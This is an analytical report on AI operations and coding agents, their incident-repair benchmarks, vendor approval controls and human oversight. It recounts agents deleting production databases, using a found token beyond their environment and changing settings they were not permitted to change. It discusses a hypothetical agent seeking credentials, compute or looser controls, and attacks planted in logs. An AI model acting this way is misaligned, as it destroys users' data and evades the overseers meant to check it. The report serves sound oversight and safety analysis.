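Human oversight had worked earlier that evening, when Grigorev read Terraform's list of changes and saw that it was wrong. The second time, he was judging Claude's explanation, which would have been sound if the state file had been the one he had in mind. The command also ran with automatic approval, which skips Terraform's request for confirmation. A plan for the destroy command would have listed the production database. Approvers should therefore insist on seeing the tool's list of planned changes, however sensible the agent's reasons sound.

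AWS support staff found a snapshot that wasn't visible in Grigorev's account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Without it, the older courses' data would have been lost permanently. Grigorev had upgraded his support plan to get a faster answer, which added about 10% to his bill.

Grigorev then stopped letting the agent run Terraform. It can still help him write a plan, but he reads every plan and runs the commands himself. He also turned on deletion protection, which makes AWS refuse to delete the database. This would probably have saved the database despite his approval, although he recognises that another command can switch the protection off. His other precautions were backups outside Terraform's control and a nightly job that restores a backup and runs a query on it. The nightly test is especially useful because he had never fully tested restoring the snapshots he relied on.

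### A token on a laptop, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database while working on the company's staging environment, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had no opportunity to refuse the deletion. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments, and Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some of his customers can't operate without it.

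This is the best documented of the 2026 cases, because the cloud provider, Railway, also published an account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token stored on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a command that deleted a storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that its setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

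Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, and the company's own agent prepares destructive changes for a person to review. The API that the agent in this incident used had neither protection and deleted the volume immediately. An approval step covers only the interface it is built into, and an agent trying to finish its task may use another interface.

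The backups also seemed to be lost. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports Crane's complaint that Railway kept them on the same volume as the live data. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Railway restored the data within days.

Railway changed its API so that every deletion, including that of backups, takes effect only after 48 hours and can be undone until then. It didn't add a human approval step, which makes sense because scripts also use the API, and nobody may be available to approve a deletion overnight. With the delay, Crane would have noticed the missing database quickly and could have restored it himself. The delay is weaker protection for rarely used data, whose deletion may go unnoticed for 48 hours. A token limited to the staging environment would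 have prevented the outage altogether, but Railway has promised only to review how it presents that choice.

### Patches approved in a hurry, November 2026

In November 2026, several large American organisations had outages within about a week, and officials ruled out cyberattacks. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that a router problem at the Federal Aviation Administration led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. Microsoft said two software bugs, one of which had gone undetected for three months, caused an outage of nearly a day in its Exchange Online email service.

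The outages at several banks and the National Security Agency are more relevant to human approval. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked them to botched security patches. AI models now find vulnerabilities much faster, and companies are hurrying to fix them before attackers can use them. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors for this work, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff.

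Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that whoever approves a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Shah was commenting as an outsider, and the banks haven't published post-incident reports that would confirm his account. But Grigorev similarly approved a command without seeing what it would delete, and he had only one command to consider, while a team with thousands of patches has far less time for each.

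Fully testing every patch would catch more faulty ones, but Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance says teams don't always have time, because attackers can exploit a known flaw in the meantime. A 48-hour delay like Railway's is therefore much harder to justify for an urgent security patch than for a deletion. A gradual rollout is a better compromise, since it leaves some machines exposed for only a few more hours.

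## How well agents diagnose and repair faults in tests

Published accounts of outages show how agents fail but not how often, because they leave out uneventful repairs. Benchmarks give a better idea of the failure rate. Researchers deliberately break a test system, so they know the cause and can repeat the incident many times. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) reported that the best agent tested restored service safely in 64.3% of its runs. Vendors advertise much higher accuracy, partly because their figures measure something different.

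### One task from start to score

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 90 incidents on live test systems. One incident uses a small social network made up of many services running on Kubernetes, with a program imitating its users. SREGym injects the fault by putting the wrong network port in the user service's settings, so requests from other services stop reaching it.

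The agent has 30 minutes. It gets metrics, logs, traces and a command line for inspecting and changing the system, but no hint about the cause of the problem. The agents in the study ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before they first tried a repair.

The agent first submits a written diagnosis. A language model compares it with the true cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether the diagnosis names the right component, describes the fault accurately and gets its extent right. Each of these three topics counts for a third of the score, and the pass mark is seven-ninths. An agent that correctly names the user service as the faulty component but describes the fault entirely wrongly, perhaps as a crash, scores at most six-ninths and fails. This grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

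The agent then makes its repair without learning whether the diagnosis passed. A program checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy again, for example by measuring how many of the users' requests succeed. Correcting the port passes this check, but restarting the service doesn't, because it comes back with the same wrong port.

### The first benchmarks and the newest scores

The benchmark *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on diagnosis but not repair, using recorded data from a telecom database, a bank and an online market. In some cases the model had to name both the component that failed and the reason, and it scored nothing if either was wrong. The prompt listed every possible component and reason, which made the task a bit like multiple choice. Claude 3.5, the best model, still solved only 11.34% of the cases.

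*AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, tested agents on live systems, and the best agent scored 59.32%. The score is probably higher because the questions are easier, since AIOpsLab splits incidents into separate tasks, some of which only require the agent to detect whether anything is wrong.

*ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark from IBM, with 42 operations incidents based on real ones in the company's own products. With GPT-4o, the researchers' agent found the cause in 13.81% of runs and cleared the alert in 11.43%. It repaired 21% of the easy incidents and none of the hard ones.

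These scores are out of date because they come from models that are about two years old. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists newer scores on the original OpenRCA test, and Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* reports them for a diagnosis-only version of IBM's ITBench. AIOpsLab's closest successor is SREGym, which includes 34 problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench.

| Benchmark | Size | Best first result | Newest result |
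|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 335 recorded failures | 11.34% of causes | 34.9% of causes (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| AIOpsLab | 48 tasks, later 100 | 59.32% of tasks | 83.3% of repairs on the problems SREGym took over (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| ITBench | 42 incidents | 13.81% of causes, 11.43% of repairs | 56.2% on the diagnosis-only version (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Only the scores in the OpenRCA row are directly comparable. LLM Stats lists just one model for OpenRCA, so newer models may do better, although *DataTrace* (2026) reports that strong models still scored well under 50% in November. Some of the rise in the ITBench row comes from a change in the test, because Artificial Analysis uses recorded snapshots instead of live systems and scores the answers differently.

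Scores on recorded data are also an imperfect guide to how well an agent repairs faults. GPT-6 Astra did best in Incident-Arena, where agents have to fix a live system, but it isn't among the top three on ITBench-AA, which uses recorded data.

### The right cause and the right repair

A vendor's accuracy figure could refer to how often an agent names the right cause, chooses the right repair, or restores service without doing further harm, and an agent that is very good at diagnosis can be mediocre at repair.

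*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 302 incidents in a test shop. The strongest language models named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a method identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, it chose an invalid repair 39.5% to 62.0% of the time. For example, an agent can recognise that a DNS fault is stopping a service from looking up the address of another service it depends on, and still propose restarting the service, which leaves the lookup broken.

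Qi and colleagues listed the valid repairs in advance, based on the faults they had injected, so a working repair they hadn't thought of would count as wrong. Their figures may therefore somewhat understate how well the agents repair faults, but the gap is so wide that this probably explains only part of it.

Agents can also repair a fault after misdiagnosing it. In SREGym, a research agent called Stratus, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired 78.5% of incidents but both correctly diagnosed and repaired only 54.8%, so about 30% of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Stratus undoes a failed repair and tries again. It needed 3.82 attempts on average after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a correct one.

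Extra attempts are harmless in a test, but in production each one is another change to a system that is already failing. If an engineer had to approve each change first, they would read nearly four proposals, most of which wouldn't work, and might well lose patience with the agent before it reached the right one.

An approver also needs evidence that supports the diagnosis. Fu and colleagues cite Cloud-OpsBench, a benchmark in which root-cause accuracy was 76% but only 38% of diagnoses had the full supporting evidence. In another benchmark, ORCA-bench, the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports.

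### Doing no further harm

Incident-Arena is the most useful of the new benchmarks for deciding how much autonomy to allow, because an agent fails if its repair does damage. It has 20 tasks on three applications, including a Slack-like messaging system with 45 services. Each agent has an hour and must pass two checks:

- **Outcome:** after the agent finishes, response times, errors and successful requests must stay within healthy limits for three minutes while traffic continues.
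- **Safety:** the repair must survive a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger, and the agent must have changed only permitted settings and left protected data intact.

Under these rules, an agent can't pass by emptying a queue to silence an alert. GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 59% of its runs across all its reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and the weakest models passed 26%.

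Of the 3,000 runs, 1,948 failed. In 448 of the failures, the agent had changed a setting it wasn't permitted to change, usually in a different part of the system from the fault. In 782, including some of those 448, the repair didn't last. A guardrail with the benchmark's list of permitted settings could have blocked the unpermitted changes, but an operator rarely has such a list because, until an incident has been diagnosed, nobody can say exactly which settings the repair will need to change.

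Many agents found the solution but still failed. They typically made their first correct change within about three minutes. In 1,638 runs they made every change in the reference solution, yet 672 of those runs failed. In about half of the failed runs, the agent stopped too early, before the system had recovered or while damage such as duplicate records remained. In nearly all the others, the agent failed a safety check, sometimes because it kept adjusting a setting it had already fixed. Agents that made no further changes after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes.

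Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the pass rate by only 4.6 percentage points, which could be chance, and multiplied the cost by 2.3. A separate program that checks recovery under load and then withdraws the agent's permission to make changes might help more.

Few benchmarks compare agents with people. Fu and colleagues cite one that does, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. In another study they cite, coding agents given vague operations instructions overstepped their limits in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. A score based only on whether the task got done would not show this. *Beyond Task Completion* (2025) makes the same point about cloud agents, which can seem to perform well while breaking policies or skipping checks.

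### Repeating the same incident

The same agent often gets different results on the same fault. Jha and colleagues ran each incident ten times with GPT-4o. It diagnosed one incident eight times, another six times and another only once. They attribute the variation to small changes in the live measurements, which can alter the model's output.

An agent's average score doesn't show how consistently it fixes each type of incident. An agent that scores 60% might fix six out of ten types every time, or fix each of the ten types 60% of the time. The first agent is much easier to automate safely, because an operator can let it handle those six types on its own. The second has a 22% chance (0.6³) of fixing any given incident three times in a row, so an operator could easily mistake it for the first after a short trial.

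Most recent benchmarks run each task too few times to show whether an agent can be trusted with a particular repair. SREGym and Incident-Arena use three runs per task and setting, as does *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 12 infrastructure tasks. Three runs are enough only for a rough average over many tasks. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their margins of error are too wide to separate models with similar scores, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

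### Text planted in logs

These repair scores also come from tests in which nobody tries to mislead the agent. Outsiders can often write into a company's logs. *LogJack* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through logs, explains that applications commonly record the user input that caused an error. If that input contains text that looks like a repair instruction, an agent reading the log may follow it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore recommends treating logs as untrusted whenever a language model reads them.

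*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which specially written requests left misleading data in monitoring records, and operations agents that read this data compromised their own systems. A filter that cleaned the records according to their structure blocked these attacks without hurting the agents' normal performance, but attackers will probably adapt once such filters are common.

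Prior approval protects less against text planted in logs than against an ordinary mistake, because the engineer would check the diagnosis against the same logs and may find that they support the proposed change. Narrow credentials still limit what the agent can do, whatever the logs contain.

### Why vendors report higher accuracy

AWS claims 94% accuracy in finding root causes, while the best model on ITBench-AA scores 56.2%. Both figures could be right, because vendors' customers mostly have familiar faults, while benchmark designers look for difficult ones. Fu and colleagues, for example, aimed their tasks at the weaknesses of leading models.

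On the SREGym benchmark, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks, but only 28.2% of new kinds of failure. One of the new problems was an intermittent disk error. Claude Code and Stratus each tried it three times and blamed the application every time, and neither proposed examining the disk.

Agents also do worse when data is missing or noisy. In ITBench, GPT-4o's repair rate fell to 2.86% on incidents without traces. In SREGym, adding brief, unrelated disturbances lowered every agent's diagnosis rate, and Claude Code's fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. Even OpenRCA's data is cleaner than what on-call engineers have to work with. Its engineers discarded 77 of 412 recorded failures because the data was missing, didn't reveal a cause or contradicted the recorded one. On-call engineers can't discard such incidents, but a vendor could get a similar effect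 by counting only the incidents in which its agent reached a conclusion.

The grading method can make an even bigger difference. ITBench counts a repair as successful when the alert clears, and Clark and colleagues note that repeatedly restarting programs would pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing anything. A vendor that asks customers whether a diagnosis was helpful also grades far more leniently than Google, whose internal tests require an exact match.

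An average score can mislead even when the grading is strict. Hu, Liu and Fu (*Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, 2026) examined diagnosis benchmarks covering 11 subsystems and warned engineers not to assume that the overall winner is best for their own system. Some vendors have begun using public tests. Datadog, for example, used SREGym when it released a new model for Bits in October. But a customer would learn more from replaying its own past incidents, including a few that its engineers found difficult, than from these tests.

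### 1,000 incidents a month

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 incidents a month and diagnoses 94% of them correctly. It misdiagnoses the other 60, and these errors probably aren't spread evenly. If 900 of the incidents are familiar and the agent gets 99% of those right, it makes 9 mistakes on them. It then makes the other 51 mistakes on the 100 unfamiliar incidents, which are often the serious ones, and gets just under half of them right.

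A wrong diagnosis does little damage until it leads to an action. Suppose the agent passes 20 of the 60 incidents it misdiagnoses to an engineer because the evidence is unclear, and proposes a wrong repair for the other 40. It will also propose wrong repairs for some of the 940 correctly diagnosed incidents. At the lowest rate that Qi and colleagues found, there would be over 370 of these repairs. Everyday incidents are probably easier, so assume a rate of 5%, or 47 wrong repairs. The agent then makes 87 wrong proposals a month, more than half of them after a correct diagnosis.

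Now suppose that one wrong action in ten does real damage, and that an engineer who reads the proposals catches two-thirds of the mistakes.

| Per month | Agent acts alone | Engineer approves each repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 87 | 87 |
| Wrong actions that run | 87 | 29 |
| Actions that do damage | About 9 | About 3 |

Approval prevents about six damaging actions a month, but the engineer has to read 980 proposals, or roughly 170 for each damaging action prevented. If she tires, she will catch fewer mistakes. From the advertised 94%, an operator can calculate only the starting figure of 60 wrong diagnoses. The operator also needs to know how often the agent declines to act, how often it picks the wrong repair, and how much damage those wrong repairs do.

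Guardrails can reduce the damage without giving the engineer more to read. If half of the nine damaging actions were deletions or changes outside the faulty service, blocking both would prevent four or five of them, even if the agent acted alone.

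## Which decisions vendors still reserve for people, and why

AWS and Microsoft already stop their incident agents from deleting cloud resources, but they agree on little else. For example, AWS requires approval for restarts in every account, while Microsoft lets Azure customers allow the agent to restart a service without approval.

### The products compared

In this table, "undocumented" means the vendor's description of how the agent acts does not answer the question. The last column lists a product that handles the decision differently or more clearly.

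| Decision | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent (the customer's run mode decides) | Google AI Operator, internal (the risk decides) | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | After approval | Alone or after approval | Alone or after approval | Datadog Bits: alone within a guardrail (preview) |
| Scaling | After approval | Alone or after approval | Alone or after approval | Kubernetes' autoscaler: alone |
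| Rollback | After approval | Alone or after approval | Alone or after approval | PagerDuty Paige: a person runs a stored workflow |
| Network change | Route after approval; firewall rule refused in August | Alone or after approval | Alone or after approval (draining traffic) | Pulumi Neo: alone in Auto mode |
| Code merge | Undocumented | Undocumented | Undocumented | Datadog Bits: a person merges |
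| Deletion | Refused | Refused | Undocumented | AWS Compute Optimizer: alone, for unused disks |
| Permissions | Refused for boundaries and passing roles | Alone or after approval, if its identity may assign roles | Undocumented | Pulumi Neo: has the user's own permissions |
| Purchase commitment | Undocumented, but never without approval | Undocumented | Undocumented | AWS FinOps Agent: can't buy |
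| Unfamiliar incident | Investigates alone, repairs after approval | Alone or after approval | Passes it to a person | PagerDuty Paige: limited to stored workflows |
| Emergency stop | A person turns off agent actions | Undocumented | A person presses the Red Button | Autoscalers: Google advises a kill switch |

AWS's entries apply only to operations it lists as supported actions. Google gives adding capacity and draining traffic as examples of AI Operator's repairs, and presumably treats restarts and rollbacks the same way.

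Google reserves more for people than Microsoft does when an incident is unfamiliar. Google's AI Operator passes unfamiliar incidents to an engineer, whereas Azure's agent in Autonomous mode may try to repair any incident its response plan covers, even if nobody has seen the fault before. Google's approach looks safer, given how much worse Claude Code did on SREGym's new kinds of failure. But it depends on the agent recognising that a fault is new, because an agent that confidently mistakes a new fault for a familiar one won't call an engineer.

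Purchases are the least settled category. According to AWS's *Agent guardrail controls*, FinOps Agent can affect other systems only by creating Jira tickets, commenting on them, and posting Slack messages. Ops Agent's limits are less clear, because the ready-made role AWS supplies for it doesn't exclude the services that sell reserved capacity. If AWS's list of supported operations includes such purchases, only the approver can stop a mistaken three-year commitment.

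People need to be able to stop an agent themselves in an emergency. Takayama shows the setting that turns on Ops Agent's actions. An operator can presumably turn it off again, though this may not interrupt a change already under way. Google's Papapanagiotou and colleagues also require automatic circuit breakers, which stop an agent that gets stuck in a loop or uses too many resources. These would matter most at night, when nobody is watching the agent.

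### Fixed limits and defaults

An AWS customer can't switch off the approval step, the list of supported operations or the ban on deletion. Microsoft's refusals to delete resources or touch Key Vault seem equally fixed. Most of the other entries are settings with defaults that a customer can change, including Azure's run mode, Datadog's guardrails and Pulumi's approval modes.

A security team can check a fixed limit once, but it has to keep checking a default because a colleague or the vendor may change it. Microsoft, for example, changed the default for response plans to Autonomous.

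Even when customers can't change a limit, the vendor can. Until August, Ops Agent couldn't make any changes, and AWS can add to its list of supported operations at any time. Customers can also get around the limit with another product. In Auto mode, Pulumi's Neo could apply a plan that deletes a database Ops Agent would refuse to delete. AWS doesn't try to make deletion impossible. Takayama reports that when Ops Agent declines an operation, it gives the reason and, where possible, explains how to do it by hand.

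### When approval is worth the wait

Approval pays when the harm it prevents is greater than the cost of waiting for it:

(1 − *a*) × *r* × *H* > *D* × *c*

Here *a* is the chance that the agent's action is right, *r* is the share of errors a reviewer catches, *H* is the harm of an error, *D* is the delay in minutes, and *c* is the cost of each minute of outage.

Suppose a wrong repair does $100,000 of harm, the reviewer catches half of the errors, approval takes 10 minutes, and each minute of outage costs $200. If the agent is right 95% of the time, approval prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $2,500 of harm per repair on average. The delay costs $2,000, so approval pays. At 97% accuracy, it prevents only $1,500 and no longer pays. The break-even point is 96%, from this formula:

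break-even accuracy = 1 − (*D* × *c*) ÷ (*r* × *H*)

The value of approval depends as much on the reviewer as on the agent. If the agent is 95% accurate and the reviewer catches 30% of errors instead of 50%, approval is worth $1,500, the same as if she still caught 50% and the agent were 97% accurate. Approval can therefore stop being worthwhile just because engineers have become less careful.

Whether approval is worthwhile also depends on the time of day. With a 95% accurate agent, it is worthwhile only if the answer comes within 12.5 minutes, which is easy during office hours but doubtful at 3 a.m. An uncomfortable implication is that the agent should ask for approval during office hours and act alone overnight.

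For some repairs, approval always costs more than it saves. If a needless restart interrupts service for one minute and loses no data, *H* is $200. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would save less than the $2,000 cost of waiting, so it is cheaper to try the restart without waiting for approval. This helps explain why restarts and extra capacity were among the first repairs that vendors automated.

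### Why deletion stays reserved

A mistaken deletion can be very expensive, while waiting for approval costs almost nothing. Suppose an agent wants to delete a database that seems idle and costs $500 a month. Waiting a day for approval costs about $17. If a wrong deletion would destroy $1 million worth of data and the reviewer catches half of such mistakes, approval is worth the wait unless the agent is right more than about 99.997% of the time (1 − 17 ÷ 500,000). To show with 95% confidence that an agent was this accurate, an operator would need about 88,000 correct deletions in a row.

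If an engineer can restore the database from a snapshot in two hours, at a cost of $200, the break-even accuracy falls to 83%. This is why the copy that Compute Optimizer always makes is so important.

The three-year commitment in the earlier example is also reserved for people. Each day of delay loses $96 in savings, while a mistake costs $70,080. With the same reviewer, an agent would have to be right 99.7% of the time before the company should let it buy without approval.

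The formula supports requiring approval for deletions, but not refusing them outright, as AWS does even after a person approves. Refusing makes sense if people approve deletions too casually, because the extra effort of deleting by hand raises *r*.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not account for reviewers rejecting correct repairs. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, gives a fuller criterion for the related choice of whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion includes the miss and false-alarm rates of both. In the repair example, suppose the reviewer rejects 2% of correct repairs, and each rejection prolongs the outage by 30 minutes. Approval then costs another 0.95 × 0.02 × $6,000 = $114 per repair, not counting the engineer's time and lost sleep.

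A more serious problem is that reviewers may miss the worst mistakes more often than the minor ones. Grigorev approved the destruction of his own platform because Claude's explanation sounded logical. Suppose that 90 of 100 errors cost $1,000 each and the other ten cost $991,000 each, which keeps the average at $100,000. A reviewer who catches 49 of the small errors and one of the large ones still catches half of all errors, but she prevents only $10,400 of harm per error instead of $50,000. At 95% accuracy, approval is then worth $520 per repair instead of $2,500.

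The formula is also based on average losses, so a company that a single $991,000 loss would bankrupt should pay more for approval than the formula indicates, provided that its reviewers can catch such mistakes.

The formula gives the same answer for a repair whichever company sells the agent, so it can't explain why AWS requires approval for a restart that Microsoft lets customers automate.

### Who takes the blame

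Part of the reason may be legal, since cloud contracts commonly limit what a provider owes after a failure. If an agent destroyed $1 million of data and the contract capped claims at a year's fees of, say, $20,000, the customer would bear the other $980,000. The customer therefore has more money at stake in the approval step than the vendor does.

Requiring human approval mainly gives the vendor evidence. AWS logs each change under the name of the operator who approved it, which makes it harder for a customer to argue later that Amazon's software made the decision. Barring the agent from deleting resources has a similar effect, because operators have to delete them with their own credentials.

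AWS doesn't give liability as a reason for either rule, and liability can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft sells an Autonomous mode despite that risk. In a dispute, Microsoft could also cite the customer's decision to use that mode. Before turning it on, a customer should check what the contract says about changes that nobody approved individually.

### Separation of duties and DORA

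Auditors often look for separation of duties, which means that whoever requests or makes a change can't also approve it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Its technical standards legally require the functions that approve changes to be independent of those that request and implement them. The rule covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings.

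The usual way of working with Ops Agent could break this rule, because the on-call engineer who asks the agent for a change also approves it. A bank would need a colleague to approve it instead. Azure's Review mode fits the rule better when an alert starts the investigation, because the agent proposes the change and an Administrator approves it. In Autonomous mode, no independent person approves the individual change, so the bank would have to persuade its supervisor that approving the response plan was enough.

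DORA's technical standards, however, allow firms to assess and approve emergency changes after implementing them, as long as the firms have adequate safeguards and document what they did. A bank's agent could roll back the payment service at 2 a.m., and an independent reviewer could approve the rollback in the morning. The standards also refer to independent "functions" rather than people, so a bank might argue that a separate program like Google's Actus can approve changes, though a supervisor might well disagree.

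Prior approval matters most for large planned projects. *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (Aquilina, 2026) explains that Malta's financial regulator encourages firms moving to the cloud or rebuilding a payment system to approve the changes before release and keep approvers separate from implementers. A restart, by contrast, alters no software or settings, so it may not count as a change.

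The standards also require central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, to plan to recover their critical functions within two hours. Firms must also be able to identify who performed each action in their systems. Internally, Google gives every agent its own identity, which suits this requirement. Gemini Cloud Assist, however, logs its changes as if the user had made them, which would make the requirement harder for a bank to meet.

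### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act can't explain much of the current pattern, because the relevant duties don't apply yet. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively and stop it, but the Act doesn't generally require them to approve each action. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

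Most operations agents probably won't count as high-risk even then. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Draft guidelines from the European Commission treat an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre as high-risk, but not one that manages trouble tickets or predicts network load. An agent that restarts a shop's checkout service is much more like the ticket system. In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald expects the Act's exceptions for minor supporting tasks to be of little use to systems that directly protect infrastructure.

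One of the Commission's examples gives vendors a reason to leave actions to people. A system that warns an electricity grid's control room about a likely outage isn't high-risk, partly because it doesn't act by itself and a false warning causes no outage. A vendor whose agent switched the power loads itself couldn't use that argument. By analogy, a vendor could more easily keep an operations agent for safety-critical infrastructure out of the high-risk class at L1 than at L3.

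### An agent that seeks computing power or credentials for itself

Vendors designed approval mainly to catch mistakes. But an agent might deliberately try to gain computing power or credentials, perhaps because an attacker had planted instructions or because extra access would help it finish a task. It could then choose requests that looked ordinary, and *r* would be close to zero for the requests that mattered most. Fixed technical limits would still work, since they don't depend on a person noticing the problem.

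Agents could often add servers without human approval. Azure's agent could do so in Autonomous mode if it had write permission. Google's AI Operator could do so in a minor incident, although Actus would check that the incident was open and Google's rate limits would slow repeated requests. In AWS, a person would have to approve each request but would have little reason to refuse one more server.

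Extra copies of the payment service don't give the agent computing power for its own use unless it also runs its own program on the new machine. The isolated machine where Ops Agent runs its own code wouldn't help, since AWS keeps it read-only. A quota on new servers would limit all three agents, even if every request looked reasonable.

New credentials are harder for agents to get. Ops Agent can't start a server that carries a role, and its ready-made role excludes the service that creates identities. Azure's agent can't assign roles unless a customer has given it that permission. If it lacks a permission, even to read something, Microsoft makes it ask for a person's credentials. This is a real checkpoint, though one click can cover a whole investigation. Google reserves some actions for humans and gives agents separate identities partly to enforce this, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues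 don't list the actions.

An agent might also try to loosen its own controls. AWS's ready-made role doesn't exclude the service that runs Ops Agent, so the list of supported operations and the approver would have to stop the agent from changing its own settings. Customers can also block such changes by writing a narrower role.

Using an exposed credential is the step that a person is least likely to review. All three agents can read logs without approval, and logs sometimes contain passwords. An operations agent that found a password and had a suitable tool or network connection could use it much as the coding agent at PocketOS used a stray token. The customer can prevent this by removing secrets from logs, blocking outbound connections and limiting each token to one environment.

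## How fast operators are moving from approving to auditing

The best data on how people answer approval requests comes from coding agents, which ask far more often than operations agents do. This data is only an analogy for operations work, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, while a bad change to a live system may do harm before anyone can reverse it. But the habit of clicking "approve" probably forms similarly in both jobs.

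### What people do with approval requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, gave an earlier figure of 93%. A high approval rate proves little by itself because most commands are harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

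The testers worked in a test environment and had little at stake. An engineer protecting her own production database would probably do better. Still, the cost rule's main example assumed that a reviewer catches half of all errors. If she caught only 13.6%, the ten-minute wait would be worthwhile only when the agent was wrong more than about 15% of the time.

People are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for a whole task. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they suggest that people read a request more carefully when it is rare and there is something to decide. In a separate Anthropic study of coding sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. An operations team might likewise think harder about one proposed rule for restarts than about the fiftieth request to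 approve a restart.

Many users no longer answer permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they are still watching. That kind of oversight is hard to apply to a repair made at 3 a.m., when the engineer is asleep.

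Anthropic's remedy was auto mode, in which a separate classifier checks each action and blocks dangerous ones. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August. The classifier blocked 937 of the experiment's 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. In auto mode, software approves the actions, much as Google's Actus gateway does for minor incidents, leaving people to audit the results.

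Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since customers get more from an agent that doesn't keep stopping. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is fairly weak because users may choose manual approval for riskier work. The experiment is better evidence, since the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

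Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In one incident inside the company, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier caught it, but a check that misses 11% of dangerous commands would eventually let something similar through.

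### What operations staff allow

Surveys of operations staff find that interest in letting agents act is much more common than permission for them to do so. Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) draws on responses from over 1,300 people who monitor systems for a living or manage those who do. While 77% of respondents saw some value in autonomous actions, only 49% called them very valuable or critical, the lowest score of the six uses in the survey. Another 15% were sceptical, about three times as many as for any other use.

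Small companies were the most reluctant. At companies with up to 100 employees, 35% were sceptical or saw no value in autonomous action, compared with 16% at companies with more than 1,000. One possible reason is that a small company may have just one copy of its database and nobody to spare for a recovery, though Grafana Labs finds the result surprising.

In Dynatrace's *The pulse of agentic AI* (2026), a survey of 919 leaders at large companies, 13% were building only autonomous agents, 23% only supervised ones, and the rest both. Its headline figure is that people verify 69% of agents' decisions, but elsewhere Dynatrace describes this as a share of respondents, so it is a poor basis for measuring change. Anthropic similarly estimates that a person is involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents take through its API. But Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified those actions, and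 nearly half of them were in software engineering.

The closest figure for actual repairs comes from security teams. The security company Darktrace found that 14% of security professionals let AI take some remedial actions independently, while 70% require approval first. Among executives, 18% believed their organisation let AI take such actions independently.

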